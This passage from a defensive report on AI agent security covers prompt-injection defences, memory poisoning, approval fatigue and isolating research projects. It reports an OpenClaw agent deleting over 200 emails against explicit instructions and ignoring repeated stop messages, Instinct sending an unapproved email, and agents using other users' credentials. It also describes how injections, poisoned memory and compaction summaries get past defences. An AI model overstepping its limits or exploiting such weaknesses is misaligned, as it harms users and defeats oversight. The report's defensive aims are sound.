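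No agent can keep everything secret if its task involves sending something. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore compares the defended agent with a reference agent. The defended agent is secure if an attacker using an injection can learn only what the reference agent would also reveal about the user's data.

CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. An instruction hidden in the applications database did not change the plans of the coordinating agent or the agent that queried the database. However, the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's words and added a step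 that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it individually and 0.0% with the separate channels.

Memory creates a similar opening if a planner reads notes from an earlier session. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. In its design, Tuesday's planner sees only a description of the saved item. The software retrieves the account number when the plan runs, and the number keeps the "untrusted" label it received on Monday. The software checks the whole plan before any tool runs and rejects it if an untrusted value would determine a payment.

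### Security and task completion

In its original evaluation on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL resisted attacks much better than methods that mark untrusted text or restrict the available tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another defence, later found a larger loss when it tested CaMeL on 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo. None of the attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks. SecureClaw let a few attacks through and completed 59. The comparison required adapting CaMeL's published code, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

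Girrens and Wang tested their own system with and without its checks on information flow. On AgentDojo, the checks reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, and no attacks succeeded with the checks on. When they linked AgentDojo tasks so that later requests used earlier results, the checks reduced completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded. Memory still worked fairly well, since the agent retrieved a needed earlier result in 89.9% of cases with the checks and 95.4% without them. Most of the drop in completion came from rejected plans that used an outside value in a consequential action, such as paying a genuine invoice.

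### Asking a person

A person asked for approval can sometimes check details that the software can't, for example by phoning the supplier to confirm the account number. Approval is most useful for actions the owner can't undo, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages to new recipients, and for changes to who has access. It is also worth requiring when untrusted text supplied an important part of the action, which the tags make easy to detect. The agent can usually read, write drafts and edit backed-up files without approval.

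The request for approval has to show the action exactly as the software will carry it out. If the researcher sees only "Send the draft to Dana?", they will probably agree, because they can't see the false address. A better request would include the full address, the file name, and a note that the address came from an email whose sender the software could not verify. The software should build the request from the tool call and its tags, because an attacker who has influenced the model may also influence how the model describes the action.

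Frequent requests make careful review unlikely. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 comes from an attack. The owner will see a bad request about every 25 days, after approving hundreds of good ones. If the owner is reading only one request in ten by then, the attack has a 90% chance of getting through. If the agent asked only four times a day, the owner might read every request, but this would help only if the software chose the right four actions to ask about.

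Wang and colleagues compared defences for OpenClaw and found that a defence can frequently ask for human approval and still miss many attacks. ClawSec referred 52.3% of attack cases to a person, but another 46.6% succeeded without anyone's approval. ClawBands also referred 52.3% and let another 31.8% through.

Meta says its rule can fail, for example, when a user blindly confirms a warning. It also expects approval to work poorly for background processes, where interruptions are disruptive. It is looking into having other models supervise the agent, which would reduce the number of approval requests. However, a supervising model that judges only text can, like a filter, miss a forged record that looks genuine.

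### The deleted inbox

Approval also works only if the agent stops to ask. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

This time the agent began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01 and 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept running commands. She had to run to her computer to end the processes. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she lost more than 200 emails.

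Yue attributed the failure to compaction, in which the agent's software replaces older messages with a model-written summary when a conversation nears the limit of the context window. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she said her instruction was lost in the process. This explanation is plausible, but nobody appears to have confirmed it independently. Yue was unsure of the full cause, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She had earlier tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one.

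The agent apologised and said it had saved the approval requirement in memory as a hard rule. A rule in a file that the software loads into every prompt is less likely to disappear than one in a long conversation, but Pirch and colleagues warn that later text in the context can still override it.

Yue's rule existed only as text, so it worked only while the text remained in the context window and the model followed it. Software outside the model could have enforced the rule regardless of what the summary contained. Because she wanted only suggestions, a credential limited to reading mail would have been enough. If she had later wanted the agent to delete messages, a broker could have held each deletion until she approved it, provided the agent's shell had no other access to the mailbox. Her messages did not stop the agent, but ending the processes did, because that did not depend on the model.

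### Permissions taken from a summary

Enforcement software can fail in a similar way if it takes its rules from a summary. Progent uses the latest user message to decide what to allow. Claude Code and Codex inserted the summary as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded, so Progent would treat a summary written by a model as if the owner had written it.

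In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer because the user only asked a question. The conversation is then compacted, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. At the next request, Progent reads the summary and permits the same transfer.

When a small model wrote the summaries, attackers succeeded in 31 of 100 cases under Progent after compaction, compared with 33 of 100 without any defence. Newer models usually marked injected commands as suspicious in their summaries but rarely marked false data. In one test, the user had already said whom to pay, and an attacker's notice gave a different payment account. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed payment to the attacker's account, while those derived from a newer model's summary allowed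 it in 91% or 59% of cases, depending on which model derived the permissions.

Fei and colleagues had changed Progent to derive new permissions for each request. Progent normally fixes permissions at the first request, which avoids this problem but makes the agent much less useful. In tests with two tasks in a row, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with fixed permissions and in 41 of 60 with new permissions for each request.

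Their solution keeps the user's words separate from the summary:

1. When a message arrives from the user, the software attaches a code computed with a secret key. Anyone who changes the message without the key makes the code invalid.
2. During compaction, the software copies the user's messages word for word. The agent still reads the summary.
3. Before deriving new permissions, the software checks that every user message is present, unchanged and in the original order. If any check fails, it permits no actions.

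Checking that no message is missing prevents an attacker from removing a later cancellation to keep an earlier permission in force. In 40 attacked test cases with this protection, the attacker never completed an action. An attacker can still block the agent by making a check fail. The protection also does not help the owner decide whether an invoice is genuine, because the owner's instruction allows the account number to be taken from the invoice.

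For a simple rule such as Yue's, a fixed setting is safer than this system, which still relies on a model to translate the user's words into permissions.

### Separation and the general assistant

People want a general assistant to read something and work out what to do about it, as a human assistant would if asked to "deal with this morning's mail". A planner that cannot see the mail has no basis for choosing whether to book a room, correct a file or pay a bill. If its plan covers every possibility, the content of the mail will determine which actions the agent takes, which the separation was meant to prevent.

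Ma and colleagues note that people usually leave some details or actions for the agent to find in what it reads. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action at all, so the requests least suited to a fixed plan are also the most dangerous to handle without one.

Working on a screen makes planning harder, because the planner has to prepare for every window and error message it might encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL's approach to such tasks, and its plans for tasks in Chrome averaged about 51 tool calls and 52 branches.

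Better planning models may reduce the loss of usefulness. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones. More capable models can write plans that cover more situations, but they still can't base a plan on requests in an email that hasn't been read.

*CaMeLoT* checks a plan against the rules before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives the failing sequence of steps and tries again, perhaps by adding a missing request for approval. Girrens and Wang give their planner only one attempt because they worry that it could keep revising an unsafe plan until the software accepts it. Their choice is more cautious, but it means that a task fails even when the planner could have corrected the error.

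Developers can also apply strict checks only where an error would do serious damage. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that let an agent read untrusted data freely and block only certain dangerous actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes levels of enforcement that get stricter as the risk rises. SecureClaw's results suggest that a less rigid design can keep an agent much more useful, but that a few attacks will succeed.

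The objection is therefore strong against applying one strict rule to everything a general assistant does, but weaker for an agent that works on a single research project. The interview agent needs only a few powerful actions, such as emailing participants, changing appointments and posting, and the researcher can write the rules for these in advance. It can summarise mail and draft replies without a fixed plan, as long as it cannot send anything in those sessions and its notes stay out of sessions where it can.

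Some requests still need a value from an untrusted source, such as the account number on a new supplier's invoice. The researcher can confirm the account number by calling the supplier on a phone number that did not come from the invoice. Otherwise, they risk paying a forged invoice.

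## Why access and memory should not pass from one research project to another

When the interview study ends, the researcher may want to reuse the agent for the next study because it already has a working mailbox, an account with followers, a configured computer and months of notes. But the agent still holds everything it needed for the interviews, and the rules the researcher wrote for them may not suit the new study.

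A safer default is for a new project to start with only the memory, credentials, accounts and host access that its owner newly grants. A project is a piece of research with its own purpose, protocol and responsible people. Host access means rights on the computer where the agent runs, including its files, saved logins and scheduled jobs. Inheritance means carrying any memory, credentials, accounts or host access into another project without a new grant.

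This default still allows a good deal of reuse. The researcher can keep the same model, software and setup script, since none of them contains anything from the earlier study. They can also give the new agent a folder that the old one used, after deciding that the new project needs it. The default is stricter than Ding and colleagues' rule that authority may not grow without a new grant, because an agent that kept all its old access would satisfy that rule.

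Five arguments support the default. They rest on different premises, and some are better reasons for issuing new credentials than for emptying the memory.

### Permission for one purpose

Participants who let an agent read their interviews agree to a particular study. Their permission may not cover the next study if it has a different purpose. That depends on the terms under which the researcher obtained the data, which vary a lot.

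Under the GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data only for stated purposes and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. This principle, called purpose limitation, has an exception for research. Without the exception, it would seem to bar one research project from inheriting another's personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained the exception in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (April 2026). Under the guidelines, a second research purpose counts as a new use of the data, but the researcher can presume that it is compatible with the first. In one example, an institute gathers public social-media posts to study a written dialect, then uses them to develop a spelling app for another research project. The institute does not have to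 test whether the two purposes are compatible, but it must check that the new use has a legal basis.

European law therefore limits what researchers can keep between projects, but does not require them to delete everything. If a second study goes beyond what participants consented to in the first, the researcher needs fresh consent or another legal basis. Researchers can ask at the outset for broad consent, which covers an area of research, if they add safeguards. The EDPB would also let them store data for a later project, or for a specified area of research if they cannot yet name the project, but not for research in general. An agent that keeps participants' details in case they prove useful has no purpose more specific than research in general. Applying the guidance to an agent's notes is an inference, but notes about identifiable participants are personal data too.

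The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets stricter terms for human genomic data to which it controls access. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies a generative AI model developed with such data as a derivative of the data. Researchers may not share the model with anyone who lacks approval or keep it when the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project. They also may not include the data in prompts to public AI tools.

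The notice covers models and their parameters, so applying it to an agent's notes is also an inference. But a note that records a participant's genetic variant reveals the data much more directly than a model's parameters, and a researcher would need a good reason to treat it more leniently. NIH (2025) proposed revising its data-sharing policy in December 2025, so researchers should check the current terms.

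Some data has to stay on the system where researchers analyse it. In a trusted research environment, approved researchers work remotely on sensitive data, usually in a separate workspace for each project. The EDPB gives the example of an education agency that holds pupils' grades and teachers' diaries about the pupils' well-being. To get access, researchers submit a plan for their individual project, listing the data they need and why. They can download aggregate results but no personal data. If an agent kept its memory when it moved from such a workspace to another project, it could take with it a summary of a teacher's diary entries about one pupil, which the researcher had no right to download.

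Ethics committees also review a particular plan. In 2025 there was an outcry when it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling its members. According to The Washington Post (2025), the university's ethics committee had reviewed a project of four studies, including the chatbot study, on reducing polarisation in "value-based political discourse". Notebookcheck reports that the forum's moderators accused the researchers of switching from the approved values-based arguments to unapproved personalised ones. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, a University of Melbourne commentary in Pursuit, makes the same charge and describes replies based on guesses about each person's age, race, gender, politics and location.

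The university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) adds that the researchers had not followed the committee's recommendations and that the university planned stricter reviews. These accounts do not establish whether the personalised replies went beyond the approval, and the case did not involve an agent that inherited memory or access. But it shows that changing the method within one study can raise new ethical questions. An agent that carried guesses about Reddit users into a second study would raise further questions that the committee had no chance to consider.

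Permission is therefore a strong reason not to let a new project inherit access and memory when the terms limit the data to one project, as NIH's do, and a weaker reason when participants gave broad consent. It applies mainly to data, because researchers can lawfully use their own mailboxes for another study. The argument for new credentials must therefore be based on security.

### University rules for agents

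Some universities now regulate agents directly. The University of Helsinki (2026) prohibited OpenClaw and similar programs on its centrally managed devices from 7 May. The ban includes IronClaw and Nanobot, which resisted more attacks than OpenClaw in Pirch and colleagues' tests. People who study AI can apply for permission to use OpenClaw, but only in an isolated environment and with limited-rights accounts created for the purpose. The agents may process only open or synthetic data. These conditions come close to requiring a fresh start for each project, because accounts created for one study would have no purpose in the next, but they do not mention memory.

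The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* prohibits unattended agents on the university's high-performance computers and tells users not to put passwords, private keys or tokens in prompts or an agent's context. A researcher who follows the second rule cannot let the agent keep a key in its notes, since the notes enter the context when the agent reads them. The university's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*, which covers the same computers, adds that safeguards written only into prompts do not count as human oversight.

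*AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters*, a guide from one of Harvard's research computing centres, makes the account holder responsible if an agent breaches a data use agreement, the contract that governs a restricted dataset. If a researcher uses one agent for three such datasets in a row and it remembers all of them, one careless message could breach three agreements.

None of these documents tells researchers to reset an agent between projects. They support separate accounts, keeping secrets out of memory and holding a named person responsible, but the case for a full reset needs other arguments.

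### A leak that neither project allows

Suppose the researcher runs two studies. Project A's agent reads public replies to a social-media account and posts answers. Project B's agent reads confidential interview transcripts on a computer with no network connection. The table compares the two agents on the three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta".

| Agent | Private data | Untrusted content | A way to send data out |
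|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | None | Public replies | Public posts |
| Project B | Interview transcripts | At most, what participants said | None |
| A new project that inherits from both | Interview transcripts | Public replies | Public posts |

A stranger can deceive Project A's agent, but that agent has no transcripts to reveal. Project B's agent has transcripts and may misread them, but it cannot send anything out. An agent that inherits access and memory from both projects could publish a transcript after reading one hostile reply. The researcher may have reviewed both projects carefully without considering this leak, because it could not happen in either one alone. The agent could also leak private information without an attacker, since the models in CIMemories disclosed private facts in ordinary messages.

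Revoking the new agent's access to the transcript folder is enough only if the agent never wrote down what it read. Suppose its memory contains the note "Participant 14, the island's only midwife, reported her hospital for hiding an injury." Someone asks the public account whether the study included any midwives, and the agent retrieves the note and mentions the complaint. Anyone on the island can then identify the midwife. Because the agent never opens the folder, the operating system does not check the folder's permissions, and the file log shows nothing unusual.

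Filters may miss such notes. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) calls it memory laundering when a summary transforms contaminated content and a later session reuses it. According to Liu and Ding's description of this work in *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), summaries carried toxic content past a classifier, and cleaning them afterwards failed. A filter that searches for participants' names would similarly miss the midwife, because the note doesn't name her.

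The number of possible leaks grows quickly as projects accumulate. Count one path for each pair of a source the agent can read and an outlet it can write to. Suppose five projects have three sources and two outlets each. With a separate agent for each project, there are:

**5 × (3 × 2) = 30 paths**

If all five agents can use everything, they share 15 sources and 10 outlets:

**(5 × 3) × (5 × 2) = 150 paths**

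Each of the extra 120 paths leads from one project's source to another project's outlet. Pooling *n* such projects multiplies the number of paths by *n*.

Closing the old accounts while keeping the memory removes only some of these paths. The agent on the fifth project would then have two outlets but could still draw on notes from all 15 sources, giving it 30 paths of its own instead of 6.

The count measures how many ways a leak could happen, not how likely one is. Many paths carry harmless data, and one path from the transcripts to a public account matters more than a hundred harmless ones. A summary also contains less than its source. But the count gives a fair idea of the reviewer's work, since a researcher who pools five projects has to consider 150 combinations instead of 30.

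### Old logins in a shared memory

Pooling memory can also expose one user's credentials to an agent working for another. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied agents that serve many users from one memory, which held 763 past logins. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes retrieved for the agent included another user's login. The agents rarely used these logins, doing so in at most 3 of 60 runs when they received the notes in their original form.

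The researchers then removed the user's own login for one app and presented a single login belonging to someone else as the user's record. Seven models used that login in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43% of runs. When the user's own login was also in memory, misuse nearly disappeared.

A new project could easily resemble this stress test, with an agent that has no login of its own yet and inherits a note presenting Project A's login as current. This is an inference, because So and colleagues studied users rather than projects. They also designed the test to provoke misuse.

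Their results also support an easier remedy than a fresh start. When notes differed only in whether they named the login's owner, adding the names reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1 of 305. Labelling every record with its project might prevent most accidents in the same way. However, much of the misuse returned when a note named the wrong owner, and only separate stores kept other users' logins from reaching the agent. An attacker who controls an agent could also tell it to ignore the labels.

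AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends separate memory stores, with access between them only where someone has granted it. It allows stores that developers deliberately design to be shared, such as product information for several support agents. Customers may not get this separation by default, since the AgentCorruption flaws on AWS's platform let one agent read another's memory.

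### Poisoned notes in a new project

Inheritance gives an attacker more time. The planted records in Trojan Hippo Bench still worked after 100 harmless sessions, so they could easily outlast a short project. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested delayed attacks of this kind and found that leading agents were vulnerable even when they mostly resisted attacks within a single request. Reusable skills were the most vulnerable kind of stored state, so a researcher who deletes an agent's notes but keeps its skills because they seem less sensitive may leave an attack in place.

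Suppose each project has a 10% chance of leaving behind a poisoned record that nobody notices. If every project inherits everything from those before it, the fifth has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of starting with at least one such record. An agent that starts fresh avoids this inherited risk, though it still faces the new project's own 10%. The 10% is an assumption, but any such risk accumulates in the same way until someone finds the records.

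The damage from inherited memory depends on the new project. Project B's agent has no network access, so it could not follow an inherited instruction to email its transcripts to a stranger. But a false note that the team counts "no answer" as agreement could still spoil its analysis.

Harmless-looking notes can be confidential too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that serves a research group and saves one member's preferred settings for crystallography experiments. Few people would think to mark such settings as confidential, but when another member asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the notes and reveals an unpublished line of research.

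The researcher can prevent some of this without deleting anything. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which separate stores, a filter on each record's owner, and an ownership check on retrieved text each stopped one user's records from reaching another user. By analogy, the researcher could archive Project A's memory where Project B's agent cannot read it.

But clearing the memory may not be enough. Lin and colleagues also describe agents that researchers gave harmful goals through their system prompts. The agents could store these goals for a later agent to pursue, even if that agent might run on a different model. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. An agent that starts Project B with an empty memory could therefore still pick up goals from Project A if it works in Project A's old folder.

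Even new folders don't protect against a contaminated document that the researcher brings in. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies an attack that spreads between assistants with separate private memories through files their users create and exchange. A report that Project A's agent wrote could carry an attack into Project B in the same way. Project B's agent should treat the report as untrusted content, even though it came from the researcher's own earlier work.

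### Earlier memory as a source of error

In the forum post *Chat history and Knowledge should be scoped to workspace, not shared globally*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reports asking its agent what to do next on one project and getting a plan that included features from another. According to the post, the tool kept conversations and saved knowledge from every workspace in one pool. As a workaround, the user added a file to each project telling the agent to ignore the others. This is one person's report, and Google may have changed the tool since. The user spotted the mistake within about a minute because the features clearly didn't belong, but a similar mistake in a statistical analysis would be less likely to stand out.

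In an experiment, inherited memory can make the conditions under comparison more alike. Suppose Project A's agent learned which friendly phrases get people to reply, and Project B compares friendly invitations with formal ones. If the agent remembers the phrases, it may use them in the formal invitations too. Say friendly wording truly raises the reply rate by 10 percentage points, and 40% of the formal invitations gain the full benefit from remembered phrases. The measured effect is then:

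**true effect × (1 − contaminated share) = 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6 percentage points**

The researcher cannot recover the true effect without knowing how many invitations the memory influenced.

Telling the agent to ignore its old notes may not help much. Liu and Ding gave a model 300 questions in which a stored claim contradicted the evidence provided. The claim misled the model 91.7% of the time when the memory was inserted unchanged, and never when the memory was left out. Methods that filtered the memory or labelled how the model could use it only reduced the rate to between 82% and 85%. Every question contained a conflict, so these rates do not indicate how often memory would mislead a research agent. Another model judged the answers, and no person checked its judgements on this task.

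Liu and Ding also cite *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether memory from one area of a user's life inappropriately affects answers about another. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. PersistBench tested conversational assistants and left tests of agents with tools to future work.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of fresh and inherited memory. Agents did 15 tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science problems. One version drew lessons only from the current task, while the other combined lessons from all the tasks so far and finished 203 points behind. If this is the total over the 15 tasks, the gap averages about 14 points per task. A model that reviewed the lessons classed them as too general about five times as often in the accumulated memory.

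Much of the damage seems to come from repeated rewriting. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents solved 43.2% of puzzles when they kept rewriting their lessons and 76.6% when they kept the raw records of earlier work. A better memory system could therefore recover some of the lost performance. More capable models also declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% with no memory, rose to 80% while managing its own memory, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above the 40% it scored without memory.

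*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule learned from one kind of programming error can enter prompts about another kind through a shared memory. It proposes controlling which tasks retrieve each rule, which would limit this interference while keeping useful rules that a memory reset would erase. This could work between research projects if the software could identify which lessons applied to the new study, but a study unlike earlier ones gives it little information for doing so.

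Biases do not always pass from one agent to another through memory. *Memory Contagion* (2026) tested whether an evaluator's preferences spread to later agents through stored experience. A preference for longer answers spread on older models, but a preference for answers that cite authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. Someone who finds an odd result from an agent with inherited memory therefore cannot assume that the memory caused it.

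Unlike a human researcher's experience, an agent's memory can be emptied before a new study, and another laboratory trying to reproduce the result can start with an equally empty one. If the agent had kept three years of notes, the laboratory would need those notes, and the researcher might be unable to share them because they contain participants' confidential details.

### Attributing an action to a project

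When an agent causes harm, the researcher has to work out which project it was serving. The University of Arizona's policy treats an agent's actions as those of the account holder, which identifies a person but not a project, and warns that agent activity can be difficult to reconstruct. Suppose an agent uses the same mailbox token for Projects A and B, and someone receives an email that quotes an interview participant. The mail log contains the token and the time. If the agent worked on both projects that afternoon, the researcher may not know which ethics committee to notify.

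Checking whether an agent completed its task may not reveal that it used someone else's account. So and colleagues found 29 runs that passed the benchmark's official check even though the agent had used another user's login. In one run, which passed all nine tests, the agent bought the earphones its user had requested but paid with another person's saved card.

Separate credentials for each project solve much of the attribution problem, because the logs then show which project's token was used. This works even if the agent keeps its memory, so the attribution problem is a better reason to issue new credentials than to clear the memory.

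Memory still matters when the researcher needs to know why the agent acted. A log may show that an email was sent with Project B's token even though its content came from a Project A note. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) points out that overall accuracy scores do not identify which relationship between memories caused an error. A log of the records the agent retrieved would narrow the search, but it may not identify the cause because a model may draw on several records at once.

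### A missing controlled comparison

There may be no controlled experiment on whether inheriting access and memory makes agents less secure. Zhang and colleagues measured how accumulated lessons affect performance, while So and colleagues directly measured how logins cross between users. Other experiments followed attacks from one session to the next, and *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) is a benchmark for attacks that carry over. Applying these findings to a change of research project requires inference.

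A direct test would give copies of the same agent the same new project. One copy would inherit everything from an earlier project, another would start fresh, and a third would receive a few reviewed notes and new credentials. Researchers would plant poisoned and confidential records in the earlier project, then measure leaks, harmful actions, completed tasks and setup time. They would have to repeat the test with several pairs of projects, because a pair that used only public data would show little difference between the copies.

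If the inheriting agent leaked no more than the fresh one, the security case would be much weaker. The limits on consent and data use would still apply, and the path count would stay the same because it depends on what the agent can reach, not on how often it misbehaves.

### What a fresh start costs

An agent that starts fresh has to relearn things that would have helped. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this objection in *Memory Transfer Learning*. They gave coding agents memories from other kinds of programming work and tested them on six benchmarks. With general lessons, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from 52.3% to 56.0%. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points.

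These gains came mostly from working habits, such as inspecting code before editing it and testing the result, and only 5.5% came from specific algorithms. Raw histories of commands and outputs raised GPT-5-mini's average by only 1.1 points and lowered its scores on two benchmarks. One of the largest gains, 8.3 points, may come from solving a single extra task, since the scores on that benchmark are consistent with a set of only 12 tasks.

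Kim and colleagues found general lessons more useful than raw records, while Zhang and colleagues often found raw records more useful. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues mostly tested agents on the same kinds of task that produced the records, where details still apply. Those details can mislead an agent in a new field. An agent should therefore keep detailed records during a project but pass on only general lessons, which are also less likely to identify a participant.

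The loss of what an agent has learned justifies a reviewed transfer, in which a person selects what moves to the new project. The reviewer can transfer a lesson such as "Run the tests before submitting", but should probably leave out one about how to persuade reluctant nurses, because it could reveal something about the participants and distort the next experiment. The reviewer should read transferred skills especially carefully, because *Plant, Persist, Trigger* showed how vulnerable they can be.

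Each project also needs time to set up new accounts and tokens, a clean environment and a list of permitted actions. If this takes a day, a group that runs ten short studies a year spends ten working days on setup. To save time, researchers may share an old password, which would be worse than an orderly transfer. A script can create most of the environment from a template, and a group can treat several small studies of public data as one project if the studies have the same purpose and owner. Setup time is a poor reason to reuse old credentials, because issuing a new token usually takes much less time than investigating the misuse of an old one.

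A five-year study that interviews the same people every spring is one project, so its agent can keep the memory it needs from year to year. Wiping that memory each spring could lead the agent to classify the same answer differently, which would make participants seem to have changed when they hadn't. When a follow-up study has a new purpose, the researcher can give the new agent the original data under the new study's terms. This is better than relying on the old agent's notes, which may have lost important qualifications.

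A researcher could abuse this exception by calling an entire career one project. A practical test is whether the new work needs a changed ethics approval, fresh consent or another data agreement. If it does, the agent should start without the earlier project's access or memory.

An account's audience is harder to replace. If Project A spent two years gaining 5,000 followers, starting Project B with a new account could delay its recruitment by months. But those people chose to follow Project A, and the account's inbox may contain private questions from participants. The researcher can announce the new account on the old one and let followers decide whether to move, though many will not. Alternatively, a laboratory can own a permanent account and give each project its own limited permission to post.

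The researcher can justify transferring the account itself if the two projects have similar aims, the followers learn about the change, and the new agent cannot open the old private messages. The new agent should still receive its own token.

Some research is about long-term memory itself. Researchers studying how an agent changes over a year of varied work cannot reset it every month. The AI Village's agents have continuous memory, which lets observers see how early mistakes affect later work. In such a study, inherited memory is the treatment, so the protocol should specify which records carry over and for how long, and should include a control agent that starts fresh on each task. The researchers can run both agents with accounts created for the study and with open or synthetic data, as the University of Helsinki requires, so an agent can keep its old memory without keeping its old access.

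## Closing one project and starting the next

Suppose the researcher has finished the interview study and will use a new agent for the next study, on school meals. Setting up the new agent is fairly quick, but closing down the old one takes longer, and the order of the steps matters. A job that is still running can restore data the researcher has just deleted, and a researcher who closes the mailbox too early can't reset the passwords of accounts registered to it.

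### The closing procedure

1. List everything the agent holds: memory, credentials, accounts, scheduled jobs, files and the machines it can log in to. The researcher should build this list from outside the agent, because agents forget accounts they have opened. Useful sources are each provider's page of connected apps, the browser's saved logins, sign-up confirmations in the mailbox, and bills. As a check, the researcher can compare the list with a month of network logs and look into any service that is missing from it.
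2. Stop scheduled jobs and background processes. Otherwise they may save new records during the deletion, or use a refresh token to renew their access. The researcher can check by restarting the machine and watching it. OpenClaw's standard check runs every 30 minutes, so it would show up within an hour. A weekly job wouldn't, so the researcher also has to read the schedule. Emails queued with an outside service will still go out unless the researcher cancels them there.
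3. Revoke tokens and end sessions at the services that issued them, because stopping the agent does not disable a token that someone has copied. Mail-forwarding rules have to go too, since they keep sending out copies after the token stops working. The check is to make one harmless request with each old token and confirm that the service refuses it. Some services accept a token until it expires, so the researcher should try again after that time.
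4. Rotate, or replace, every secret the agent could have seen, including secrets that nobody meant to give it. It may have read a database password in a settings file and copied it into a log. Rotation comes after revocation so that the agent cannot read the replacements. Afterwards the old secret should fail, and the programs that need the new one should still work.
5. Export the records that the researcher has to keep, such as consent forms, research data and the log of messages sent. This has to happen before deletion. The researcher should open the export on another computer and compare the number of records with the original.
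6. Delete the rest, so that a thief or a later agent cannot misuse it. To make this step testable, the researcher can plant a harmless invented fact at the start of the study, for example that the project's mascot is a heron called Brindle, and search every store for the name afterwards. A match proves that a copy survived. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because a summary may have dropped the heron and kept a participant's illness.
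7. Close each account or hand it to a named person, leaving the mailbox until last. If the project had its own web domain, the laboratory should keep paying for it, because anyone who registers a lapsed domain can receive mail sent to its old addresses, including password resets. The researcher can check a transferred account by requesting a password reset and seeing where the message arrives.
8. Build the new agent from a clean image, a copy of the operating system and agent software that has never held project data. A copy of the old machine would bring its hidden files, jobs and logins along. The image needs current updates, since an old one may contain flaws that developers have since fixed. The researcher can then compare the new machine's files with the image and confirm that the agent cannot open the old folders or accounts.

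If the researcher suspects that an attacker controls the agent, they should revoke the agent's access first, even if that interrupts a job. They should then copy the disk before deleting anything, because an investigator will need the copy.

### The Instinct case

On 21 August 2026 the AI product founder Claire Vo disconnected her Google account from Instinct, a personal assistant still in private testing. She reported that three hours later Instinct summarised her emails. Instinct had kept copies of the emails so that it could search them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* reports that the newest stored email dated from before the disconnection, and that there is no confirmation that Instinct still had access to her Gmail account.

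On the evidence reported, revoking Instinct's access stopped it from fetching new mail, but Google had no way to delete what Instinct had already fetched. Other accounts of the case are less careful, including an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, which describes Instinct as reading inboxes after users had revoked its access. If that were true, the revocation would have failed, and Vo could try to fix it by cancelling the token at Google.

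Another tester, Katie Jacobs Stanton of Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct had sent an email from her account without asking. Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, replied that it took such complaints seriously and had changed the assistant to block certain actions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*. Such changes could prevent another unapproved email but would not remove the copies of Vo's mail.

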